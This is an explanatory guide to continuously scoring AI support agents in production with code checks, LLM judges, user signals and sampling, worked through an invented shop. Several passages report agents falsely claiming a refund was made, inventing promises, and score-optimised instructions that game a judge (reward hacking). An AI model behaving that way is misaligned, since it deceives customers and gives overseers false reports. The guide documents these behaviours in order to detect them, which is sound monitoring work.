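# Automatic scoring of AI agents in production: building a continuous quality measure and keeping it honest

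## What automatic scoring of agents in production is

Automatic scoring of AI agents in production means using software to grade agents' live work continuously, so that the organisation running them has a current measure of how well they do their jobs. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as an order database or a payment system. "In production" means that real customers or employees depend on it. The grading software is often a language model too, and it can also make mistakes.

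An invented online shop has three AI support agents. One handles refunds, one handles orders (late parcels, changed addresses) and one answers general questions. Together they have 10,000 conversations a week. The staff don't have time to read them all, but they still want to know if the refund agent got worse on Tuesday.

Each time a customer writes, the agent reads the message, calls some tools and replies. This is one run, and the record of it, including what the tools returned, is a trace. The whole conversation, which may contain several traces, is a session. *AI Evals*, a set of answers on hamel.dev by two teachers of the subject, warns that vendors use these words differently. The choice between counting traces and counting sessions affects the pass rate, which is the share of scored traces or sessions that a scorer accepts. If one run in a three-run session is bad, the pass rate is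 67% by trace but zero by session, provided one bad run is enough to fail the whole session.

An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs. Microsoft uses the word this way for its Foundry Control Plane, a console that lists a company's agents in one place with each one's health score, costs and alerts. The shop has a fleet of three agents. A large company's fleet may be spread over many teams that rarely talk to each other.

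### Why quality can change after release

An agent's quality depends on more than its owner's code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating a language model and the software around it, working together. The company that supplies the model, the owners of the tools, and the customers control many of the other factors.

The shop's agents can start making mistakes even when the shop's own code hasn't changed. The shop might start selling furniture, and customers might ask for refunds on half-assembled wardrobes, which the instructions don't cover. The model's supplier might release a new version that follows an old instruction more literally. The courier might change the format of its delivery dates, causing the orders agent to misread them. *Generally Available* (skohlmeier, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, gives a similar list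 and adds stale documents, because an index that was fresh last month may now give the agent outdated text.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in live or pilot use. Some teams kept several models running, in one case old models alongside their replacements, because prompts and tests had become tied to the behavior of one model and a newer model could break the agent. Switching to a more capable model can therefore make an agent worse, at least at first.

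Ordinary error monitoring tends to miss all this. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes a retail assistant that answers quickly and calls its tools without a fault, but recommends a change to an order before checking whether the order is eligible. This mistake causes no server error, so a person or a program has to read the conversation to notice it.

### Tests before release and scores after it

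Most teams that evaluate agents begin with tests before release. A test is a fixed case whose author knows what should happen. Anthropic gives an example in which an agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. Afterwards, the ticket must be marked as resolved and the refund as processed. A language model also grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The team can run the same case before every release, so a falling score usually means something broke.

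The weakness of a test set is that it holds only the cases somebody thought of. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 140 people that the technology outlet VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Such failures are clearly not unusual, although the respondents were self-selected and the figure doesn't show how often the failures happen.

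Live traffic, by contrast, consists of real requests, including ones nobody imagined. Anthropic says production monitoring provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform" but also that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both are right, because live traffic is the best evidence of what customers ask and what the agent does, but it comes without a record of what the agent should have done.

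Sometimes developers find out only later whether an agent acted correctly. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learn of its mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Coding agents are an exception, since a program can be compiled and tested within minutes. The shop's agent is more like the insurance agent, because a wrong refund may not show up until the monthly accounts, if it shows up at all.

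The AWS guide *Evaluation types* uses the same division. AWS's batch service can compare an agent's sessions with expected responses that the customer supplies, while its online service samples live sessions and scores them as they arrive.

### One refund conversation through the pipeline

For example, a customer writes to the shop on Monday asking for a refund on a kettle. The refund agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $45 and was delivered 40 days ago. It fetches the refund policy, which allows 60 days. It sends $45 through the payment system and replies that the money will arrive within five days. The customer asks whether that means working days, and the agent says yes. The whole conversation is one session, and it contains two traces, one for each customer message.

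Suppose the shop uses the service described in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors*. An online monitor can work only from what the agent has recorded, so Google requires the record to include the agent's name and description, an identifier for the conversation, the messages in and out, the agent's standing instructions and the definitions of its tools. The identifier connects the question about working days to the kettle, which the second trace alone would not do.

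About every ten minutes the monitor goes through a loop of three steps, which Google Cloud names query, evaluate and report. In the query step it looks for traces that match a filter, such as all runs of one agent or all runs above a certain length, and takes a set percentage of them up to a cap. The cap limits the bill. If the shop scores 10% of its conversations, the share that AWS gives as an example, then each round covers about ten new conversations and scores one. (Which one it should be is a question of sampling.)

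If the reply about the kettle is drawn for scoring, the customer has already read it, so the monitor can't change what was sent. hamel.dev uses the word "guardrail" only for a check that runs before the customer sees a reply and can block it. Guardrails have a few milliseconds to decide, so they are mostly simple rules. Scoring after the fact can be slower and use a large model.

In the evaluate step the scorers do their work. They come in three kinds:

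- A programmatic check is ordinary code, and it gives the same result every time for the same trace. Here it confirms that the refund did not exceed the price of the kettle and that the payment system holds a record of it. The second part matters because an agent can write that it has done something when it has not.
- A judge is a language model with criteria to apply. Here it reads the trace and decides whether the reply agrees with the policy that the agent fetched.
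- A user-behaviour signal comes from what the customer does, such as complaining or clicking thumbs-up. The shop would collect this from its own records, often days later, and only from the few customers who react at all.

In the report step, the monitor writes the results back to the logs and sends the numbers to Google's general monitoring system. An engineer can open the kettle conversation and read its scores and the reasons for them, or look at a chart of the refund agent's scores over time.

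Then a person or a program acts on the score. The shop might set an alert for when the refund agent's pass rate drops below some level. Microsoft advises engineers to rule out three other causes of such an alert before they change the agent: a tool that is down, a surge in one type of request, and a change to the scorer itself. The last is easy to forget, but an edit to the judge's instructions can move the score even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

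Amazon and Microsoft both sell this kind of service. Amazon's became generally available at the end of March 2026 with 13 ready-made scorers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), and customers can add their own judges or code. Microsoft's followed the same pattern and became generally available the same month.

The kettle refund was a mistake. The shop had cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 the week before, but the policy tool was still returning the old page. The refund still passed both the check and the judge, and the customer clicked thumbs-up. Microsoft's service also has a scorer for whether the agent retrieved relevant material, and the refund might well have passed that too, since the old page was on the right subject.

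The shop cares about its agent's true quality, which it can estimate through careful human review or by waiting for outcomes such as the monthly accounts. The automatic scores are proxies, which are measurable substitutes for true quality that usually rise and fall with it. The judge in this example measured agreement with a fetched document, which on most days is a decent proxy for a correct refund.

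### Watching an agent and changing it

The shop can use its scores to monitor the agent, investigating when the pass rate falls. It can also use them to improve the agent, by trying new instructions or a new model and keeping whichever version scores best. A scorer that is good enough for monitoring may be dangerous to use for choosing between versions.

Suppose, for example, that the refund agent handles 90% of conversations correctly. The judge passes all of those and half of the bad ones, so the dashboard shows 95%. If the agent gets worse and handles only 80% correctly, the dashboard shows 90%. Both scores are too high, and the drop looks half its real size, but the score still falls when quality does. That may be good enough for monitoring, where an error means a wasted afternoon or a problem found late.

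Now suppose the judge misses bad replies that sound confident, such as when the agent states that a refund has gone through when it has not. The shop tries twenty versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. One version makes the agent sound certain every time. The agent still gets 10% of conversations wrong, but the judge now misses all of those errors, so this version scores 100% and the shop keeps it, even though no more customers get correct answers than before. Choosing versions by score favors those whose errors the judge misses as well as those that make fewer errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

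An engineer who rewrites an agent's instructions until its score rises is running the same process by hand, only more slowly. Programs now do this too. The agent optimizer that Microsoft (2026) announced in June evaluates an agent, generates new configurations and ranks them for deployment. In the fuller cycle that Microsoft described in November, live scores also help decide when to change the agent. A scheduled job checks the recent scores and, if it confirms a drop, samples traces for people to label. The optimizer then searches over instructions, tool descriptions and models, and an engineer reviews the winning version before release.

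### How common the practice is

The most direct figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025. Of all respondents, 37.3% said their organisation evaluated agents on live traffic, and 52.4% said it ran tests on fixed sets. Among those with agents in production, 44.8% evaluated on live traffic and 22.8% did no evaluation. Recording is far more common than scoring. In this group, 94% had some means of observing what their agents did. The figures are a year old, and they may well be high for business at large because LangChain sells tools for this work and 63% of its respondents were in the technology industry.

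Pan and colleagues asked practitioners with deployed agents which evaluation methods they used. Of the 31 who answered, 74% used human review, 52% (16 people) used a language-model judge and 42% used rule-based checks, with more than one answer allowed. The interviews are more informative. Every interviewed team that used a judge also used human reviewers, and some sent the replies that the judge scored with the least confidence to experts and spot-checked the rest.

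In a larger survey, Splunk, a software company that sells monitoring tools, asked 2,050 IT and engineering staff about the agents they use to find out why systems have failed. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% rely on such agents frequently and 56% cannot measure the quality of their output.

The evidence on releasing changes based on automated scores is thinner. Plumb reports that 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already did this for some low-risk changes, with no human review, and another 24% were building towards it. The combined 56% was down from 75% a month earlier. VentureBeat surveyed a separate self-selected group each time, so differences in who answered probably explain some of the drop. However, the share also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

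## Choosing and writing the scorers

The kettle refund passed because the shop chose its scorers without first finding out how its agent fails. hamel.dev recommends that somebody who knows the customers read real traces and list the failures that matter before building scorers for them.

That person reads at least 30 traces and writes a free-form note on anything that looks wrong, including faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing tracking link. At first, noting only the earliest failure in each trace is enough, because later ones often follow from it. An AI assistant can then search for similar cases, but using it sooner can bias the person with its guesses. The person groups the notes into kinds of failure, counts them, and continues until new traces reveal no new kinds. The advice is to read at least 100 traces.

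Suppose the shop does this with 100 refund conversations and finds the following.

| Failure | Conversations | Cheapest scorer that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund breaks the shop's policy | 6 | Code that compares the payment with the order and the policy |
| The reply states something that no tool returned | 5 | A judge that reads the reply and the tool results |
| The customer has to come back about the same refund | 4 | A later complaint about the same order |
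| The reply is far too long | 9 | None yet |

The last failure is the most common, but the shop had never told the agent to be brief. The shop adds that instruction first and builds a scorer only if the problem persists.

Much of the remaining choice between scorers depends on effort and running cost. A check in code is easy to write and costs almost nothing to run. A judge needs at least 100 examples labelled by people, plus weekly maintenance, so hamel.dev recommends judges only for failures that keep coming back and that code can't detect. This advice comes from teaching and consulting, and no experiment has compared it with the alternatives, but it stops teams from building laborious scorers for failures that never happen. If a rule is clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor, a team can still write the scorer before seeing any failures.

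### What each kind of scorer misses

A programmatic check can look up what happened in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to write a rule for. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this limitation on a simulated refund desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then introduced a single known fault into each copy of those runs, producing 300 faulty runs of six types to compare with 100 clean ones. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. The two types it missed were looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and adding an invented promise to the reply.

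Adding rules can catch more faults, but it can also produce too many alarms. When Mohammadi added a rule about the order of the steps, it caught all 50 runs that had skipped the policy. It also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the first eight rules. Some of those 27 may have had genuine faults, but a team that got this many alarms would probably turn the rule off.

A judge can read prose, so it can in principle notice an invented promise, but it can only use the information it receives. If an agent refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check, its reply is the same as if it had done the check. Mohammadi gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so it couldn't tell the two apart.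 The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

A user-behaviour signal comes from the person who had the problem, and it can reveal failures that nobody at the shop had imagined. But it covers only what customers notice and mind. The kettle customer, for example, had no reason to complain. Customers may also complain about a refusal that was correct.

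### Three scorers for the refund agent

The shop's first scorer is a programmatic check that the refund in the database matches the policy. For each session in which a customer asked for a refund, the code does the following:

1. It finds the order and reads the price paid, the delivery date and the type of item.
2. It reads the refund rules in force that day from the shop's own policy table. It doesn't use the page that the agent's tool returned.
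3. It works out the refund that the customer was due, which may be zero.
4. It looks up what the payment system actually sent, and fails the session if the two amounts differ.

The kettle refund fails this check because the policy table holds the new 30-day limit. The check also catches a refund that the agent announced but never sent, and one that it wrongly refused. The check only reads records. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody should issue a refund in a live system merely to grade an agent.

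The code also needs a separate result for when it can't read the order. AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator* defines one format for results, with a label and optionally a number and an explanation, and another for errors. If the shop counted errors as failures, a database outage would look like a drop in the agent's quality.

The second scorer is a judge with this question:

> Below are a customer's message, the results of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's reply. List every factual statement in the reply about the order, the refund, the shop's policy or any action taken. Beside each one, copy the tool result that supports it, or write "none". Ignore tone, length and grammar. Then write FAIL if any statement lacks support or contradicts a tool result. Otherwise write PASS.

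This judge would pass the kettle reply, since the outdated policy page supports it. It is meant to catch unsupported statements, and Mohammadi's results suggest that a general judge is poor at this. One of his faulty runs ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented promises in the experiment, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. Mohammadi did not test a separate judge for the reply, so the shop's question is a plausible remedy that still needs testing.

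The third scorer detects repeated complaints. A session fails if the same customer writes again about the same order within 14 days and is unhappy with the refund. Code can match the customer and the order number, and a small judge can tell a complaint from a thank-you. The score isn't final until the 14 days are over. Because some complaints follow correct refusals, the shop treats a failure as a reason to read the session, not as proof of a mistake.

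### Units, scales and criteria

AWS lets customers attach a scorer to a single tool call, a trace or a session. The shop's judge scores traces, because each reply must be supported by the tool results behind it. If a reply relies on results from earlier in the conversation, the shop must include those too. The policy check scores sessions, because the agent may look up the order in its first reply and make the payment in its third. Sessions are also the right unit for judging whether the customer got what they came for. If a human colleague takes over, the record should continue until the matter is settled, because many failures happen at the handover.

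Scores on single tool calls mainly help locate where a run went wrong. hamel.dev suggests separate checks on the tool's name, the inputs, the result and the state afterwards. For an order cancellation, the checks are whether the agent chose the cancellation tool, passed the right order number, got a successful response and changed the order's status before telling the customer. A valid call can still be wrong if the customer never agreed to it. A team can start by scoring whole tasks, then add these checks where it finds failures.

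All three of the shop's scorers return pass or fail. With a five-point scale, people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and it takes more data to detect a real change. If the shop wants more detail, it can split the question into smaller checks, since "four of the five expected facts are present" is easier to check than "accuracy: 4".

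hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, given only the parts of the trace it needs, and calls using one judge for everything the most common mistake with judges that disagree with people. Mohammadi's experiment supports using separate judges, at least for a small model. When the judge was shown every step but told to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund that was unauthorised or unchecked. However, it caught only 6 of the 50 runs that had skipped the policy, while the version told to check the steps caught all 50. Narrow judges require more model calls and a set of labelled examples for each judge.

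Most scoring products include ready-made criteria such as "helpfulness" and "coherence", which take no effort to set up. According to hamel.dev, these criteria "create false confidence", because an agent can be helpful and coherent while paying out refunds that the policy forbids. Low scores on them may still be a decent way to find conversations worth reading.

### Errors that judges make

Some judge errors consistently fall in one direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several found during months of running automatic improvement loops on contract review, compliance and code quality.

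In the code-quality work, a judge and human experts scored software on a five-point scale. One service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert gave it 1. Another package contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi points out that this judge had detected the fault but counted it as a strength, so telling it to be more careful would not have helped.

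A compliance judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in a contract clause, even though the agent had flagged a much more serious fault in the same clause, an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. Another judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase, although the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control the outcome, while the reviewer's was that it was the wrong type of contract. Both judges returned pass or fail, so judges that don't use scales can also make such errors.

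Teams also worry that a judge will favour an agent built on the same model. According to hamel.dev, using one model for both is usually fine if the judge agrees with people. The evidence in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) is mixed. GPT-5-mini as a judge wrongly passed 23.3% of failed runs by agents of its own family and 8.7% of those by others. But other judges were also more lenient with the agents from that family. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. With the simplest judging method, the adjusted difference was 11 points and probably real.

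### Six attempts to improve a judge

One remedy is to rewrite the judge's criteria. Wahi tried this on the code-quality judge, using 54 code directories with reference scores. The table gives the share of directories on which the judge matched the reference score exactly and the average distance between the two scores.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
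| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap on the score for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better criteria achieved nothing, even though two of them targeted faults that the judge had been missing. In round 6 Wahi changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its rationale before its score. He reasons that a language model writes from left to right, so if the score comes first, the model produces a number and then writes a justification to fit it.

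Exact agreement rose by five directories out of 54 from round 5 to round 6, but round 5 was the worst of the six rounds. The gain over the original criteria was only three directories. Each figure comes from a single run. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. No round combined the new order with the original criteria.

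The reference scores are also weaker than they sound. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model that Wahi's team had tuned to match those engineers scored the other 39, so the table mostly shows how well one model agrees with another. The paper has one author, uses one family of models and describes internal systems that nobody else can examine. Still, putting the rationale first takes almost no effort, and the shop's judge question already does. The first five rounds are a more useful warning, because a team could easily have made any of those changes, found it sensible and never measured whether it worked.

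### Failures that sound like successes

For the shop, the judge's worst error is to pass a reply such as "your refund has been processed" when no refund was made. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this kind of false claim "false success". In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, it made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks.

Advani then tested whether five judge models could tell false successes from real ones, using several kinds of instructions. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1; the best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, did not help. Confident wording seems to have misled them, since they rated conversations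 with phrases like "successfully" as much more complete, whatever had happened. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

This looks inconsistent with Mohammadi's step-checking judge, which caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. That judge probably did better because each fault he tested was a single departure from a written procedure it had been given. When he let a model run the refund desk itself, 13 of 60 runs failed, and the same kind of judge caught only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, did nothing further, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved.

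In Advani's experiment, the judges did worse than a much simpler tool, a statistical classifier trained on the words and word pairs in conversations with known outcomes. If staff could review only the 10% of conversations that each tool rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. About half of the conversations the classifier flagged were fine, so it is useful only for choosing which ones people should read. It also learns the vocabulary of one business, and did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the lost performance. Where the stakes are high, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the database, as the shop's policy check does.

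Basing the criteria on real outcomes may also help. Quinn and colleagues started with a generic judge and a set of runs whose outcomes they knew. Wherever the judge was wrong, a model read the run and revised the criteria. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of a separate set of runs. The final criteria are that the agent identified the customer, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly.

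On 52 failed runs in a customer-service simulation, the generic judge wrongly passed 9 and the new judge wrongly passed 6. The paper calls this reduction "roughly half", but it is a third. In one of the three runs that made the difference, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up" and the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent explained the savings from a downgrade that it never made.

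This is weak evidence because the overall gain in agreement was not statistically significant, and both judges, which used the same small model, marked 8 of the 10 successful runs as failed. A judge that marked every run as failed would have been more accurate than either. Adding four labelled examples to the generic criteria made things worse and raised the wrong passes from 9 to 17. Examples are a standard way to improve a judge, so it is worth testing them before relying on them.

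### Judges that look things up

When the trace doesn't contain the evidence needed to decide, a judge with tools can find it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "agent-as-a-judge" for systems that carry out their own checks before reaching a verdict, such as running code, searching the web or inspecting files and databases.

*AJ-Bench* (2026) gives its judge access to the live environment after the agent has finished. It instructs the judge to rely on the final state and to consult the agent's steps only when that state is not enough. *VeriCUA* (2026) divides the work between two models. The first keeps a list of conditions and passes any unresolved ones to the second, which inspects them under instructions not to complete or repair the agent's task. The first model can also return "uncertain", which seems sensible for a shop that would rather send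 a doubtful refund to a person than record a guess.

Giving a judge tools doesn't guarantee a better verdict. You et al. compared five such judges with ordinary ones on three shared tests and found no consistent advantage. In those tests the judge mostly picks the better of two fixed answers, so they are a poor measure of how well it finds evidence. The survey also warns that each extra step adds cost and delay, that a judge may misread what its tools return, and that access to live systems risks side effects.

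A judge can even find the right evidence and then disregard it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge queried a database and confirmed that an agent had migrated the customer data correctly. But the judge's instructions included a claim that an expert had found the task unsuccessful. The judge wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and returned the wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.7. Where possible, the shop should therefore keep opinions on whether the agent succeeded, including the agent's own, out of the evidence a judge sees. The refund rules are simple enough to check with code, so the shop doesn't need a judge with tools for refunds. Such a judge makes more sense for the general-questions agent, whose answers may depend on pages all over the shop's site.

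### A small judge trained to spot unhappy users

LangChain has trained a small judge to detect "perceived error", which it thinks applies to almost any agent (*Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks*, 2026). A perceived error occurs when the user thinks the assistant made a mistake or produced something that needed correcting. Signs include the user correcting the agent, repeating a request or rejecting an action. Because the judge relies on user behaviour, it doesn't need clicks or ratings.

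LangChain took conversations from two of its own products, 885 from an assistant that answers technical questions and 911 from a tool for building agents. It kept only the messages between user and agent and dropped the tool calls. A panel of models labelled each conversation. If the models disagreed, a second panel considered their reasons, and people labelled only the conversations that were still unresolved. LangChain then trained an open model, Qwen-3.5-35B, on the first product's conversations and tested it on held-out conversations from both products.

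| Judge | Question-answering assistant | Agent-building tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen trained on the question-answering assistant | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |

Training clearly improved the judge, even on a product absent from its training data. How it compares with larger models is less clear. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the first product, and on the second the trained judge got only one more conversation right than Claude Opus, out of 184. Only 18% of the second product's conversations had a perceived error, so a judge that never reported one would have been about 82% accurate. Accuracy was also measured against labels that came mostly from other models.

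The stronger argument for the small judge is its price. LangChain says it is 10 to 100 times cheaper than large models. *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error* (Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy, 2026) reports savings of 82% for the version that went on sale in August and up to 98% for some early customers. All these figures, including the accuracies, come from the company that sells the judge. If the savings are even roughly right, a business could afford to score every eligible conversation.

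The product needs at least two exchanges between user and agent, because it depends on how the user reacts. The shop's kettle conversation had two, so it would qualify and almost certainly pass.

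## Deciding which conversations to score

The shop's policy check only compares a few database records, so it can run on all 10,000 conversations for almost nothing. A judge costs money every time it runs, so companies often use it on only part of their traffic. Pydantic, which sells monitoring software, suggests running a cheap rule on every request and an expensive judge on 1%. The default sampling rate in AWS's developer kit is 10%. Splunk's *Configure evaluators* describes a setting that applies the sampling rate only to judges, so code checks still run on every trace.

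A team can also run a code check first and call the judge only on runs that meet some condition, an option described in Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation*. This saves money, but the judge's pass rate then covers only those runs.

### What a week of judging costs

Model suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* includes an example much like the shop, a retailer's support agent whose conversations average three turns and 12,000 input tokens. Suppose the shop's conversations are just as long, and its judge writes 500 tokens about each one because it has to list every statement with its evidence. A week of judging then takes 120 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. At the prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in December 2026, that costs:

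| Judge model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | All 10,000 conversations | A 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $14.50 | $1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $290 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $580 | $58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,160 | $116 |

Anthropic halves these prices for work that can wait, which suits scoring conversations after they end. In September, OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol matched Anthropic's current prices for Haiku and Sonnet.

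The real bill could be several times higher, because the table assumes one judge that reads each conversation once. The shop's judge scores each reply separately. If it reads everything up to that reply each time, three turns of equal length take 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, twice the input of a single reading. Five judges doing this would cost about $130 a week with Haiku and $10,600 with Fable. Langfuse, another monitoring product, shows customers how many of the past week's runs a new scorer would have matched and what a judge would cost, so they can lower the sampling rate before turning the scorer on.

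Small judges have also become much cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by roughly 80%. Scoring the week in the table would have cost about $150 before the cut and $30 after it. By September, GPT-6 Luna had brought the cost down to $14.50.

### Random, grouped and targeted samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of being selected. The shop can use a hash function to turn each session's identifier into a fixed but random-looking number from 0 to 99, and score the sessions whose number is below 10. This keeps all the traces of a session together, and nothing that happens in a conversation affects whether the shop scores it.

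If 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations pass, the pass rate for the whole week is probably within two percentage points of 90%. The precision depends mostly on how many conversations the shop scores, not on what share of the traffic they make up. A company with a million conversations a week would need to score only slightly more than 1,000 for the same precision.

Random samples cover small groups poorly. If a shop has 40 conversations a week about furniture refunds, a 10% sample will contain about four of them. tianpan.co's *Trace Sampling for Agents* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recommends sampling a minimum number of conversations from each group, such as each type of request or each tool. The shop could score all 40 furniture conversations and 10% of the rest.

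Sampling groups of conversations at different rates can also save human effort when people review some of the conversations a judge has scored. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), this saves the most effort when the judge predicts human ratings well in one large group and badly in another. People can then review few conversations from the large group and spend their time on the other.

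A targeted sample consists of runs that look suspicious. tianpan.co's *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (2026) recommends storing every run that had an error, an unusually high cost or a low score, plus a random 1–5% of the rest. A team can use the same rule to choose which runs to score. Google Cloud's monitors can filter runs by length or token use, and Grafana's can select those that had errors or used a particular tool.

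Every such signal misses some problems. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, point out that an extremely long run may be fine and that a classifier favours the problems it can already detect. They advise keeping some random traces in every batch. The kettle refund was short and cheap, caused no error and got a thumbs-up. Before the shop added its new policy check, only a random draw was likely to select it.

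### Correcting the average

Targeted sampling finds more faults, but it makes the agents look worse than they are. Suppose the shop's simple checks flag 1,000 of the week's 10,000 conversations, and the judge scores all of those plus a random 900 of the other 9,000.

| Group | Conversations | Scored | Passed | Pass rate | Conversations that each scored one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1 |
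| Not flagged | 9,000 | 900 | 828 | 92% | 10 |

Simply pooling the scores gives 1,428 passes out of 1,900, or 75.2%. This is too low because flagged conversations make up more than half of the scored ones but only a tenth of the traffic. The shop should instead weight each group's pass rate by the group's share of all conversations:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 92% = 88.8%

The pooled figure also depends on the sampling settings. If the shop scored 1,800 of the unflagged conversations and 92% of them still passed, the pooled rate would rise to 80.6% without any change in the agents. The weighted rate would still be 88.8%.

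With more complicated designs, it is easier to weight each run separately, by one divided by its chance of selection. The shop has to record that chance when it draws the sample, because somebody may change the rate later. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of the software around agents' models, records it for each run. For each combination of model and software, its main sample includes 20 runs that got full marks and 60 that did not.

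When the overall average isn't needed, the sample can be targeted. To check a judge, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the judge's possible scores. The paper states that its figures describe this sample, not the judge's average agreement over all output. A dashboard that shows unweighted scores from a targeted sample should likewise label them as describing only that sample.

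Targeting gives the shop more failures to learn from but makes its estimate of the overall pass rate slightly less precise. Its 1,900 scored conversations include 472 failures, while a purely random sample of the same size would include about 213. The margin of error on the pass rate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the random sample.

Weighting works only if every conversation could have been selected. If the shop scored only flagged conversations, no calculation could recover the pass rate of the others. Very small samples are nearly as bad. If the judge scored only nine of the 9,000 unflagged conversations, each would represent 1,000 conversations, and a single failure would lower the overall rate by ten points. Even a correctly weighted average can change from week to week because customers ask for different things.

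### Scoring everything

Lacey argues in *The Tokenomics of Trust*, a post on Splunk's blog, that companies should score every conversation instead of a sample. The failures that cost the most are rare, so a 10% sample will usually miss them, and small judge models have made full coverage affordable. Splunk sells such models and says they cost about 97% less than the largest ones. That is plausible, since Haiku costs about 99% less than Fable in the table above.

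If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of *n* runs has a probability of 0.999 to the power *n* of containing no cases. The shop's 10% sample is 1,000 runs a week, so it would miss the failure entirely in about 37% of weeks. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, the shop would have to score about 3,000 runs, which would take three weeks. If the judge recognises only half of the cases, the shop would need about 6,000 runs for the same chance of detecting one. Scoring every run would cover about ten cases a week.

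Three weeks is far too long if the failure is giving one customer's address to another. But some rare failures can be detected without a judge. One of Lacey's examples is an agent that repeats its own work for ten minutes, which a simple limit on running time would catch. Scoring every conversation with a judge is most useful for grave failures that a simple check would miss, such as a false promise in an otherwise ordinary reply.

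The judge must also rarely fail good conversations. If it wrongly fails 1% of them, scoring all 10,000 produces about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real cases. At 5% there are about 500, and the staff probably won't read them all. Sampling reduces the false alarms and the real cases by the same proportion, so only a better judge improves the ratio.

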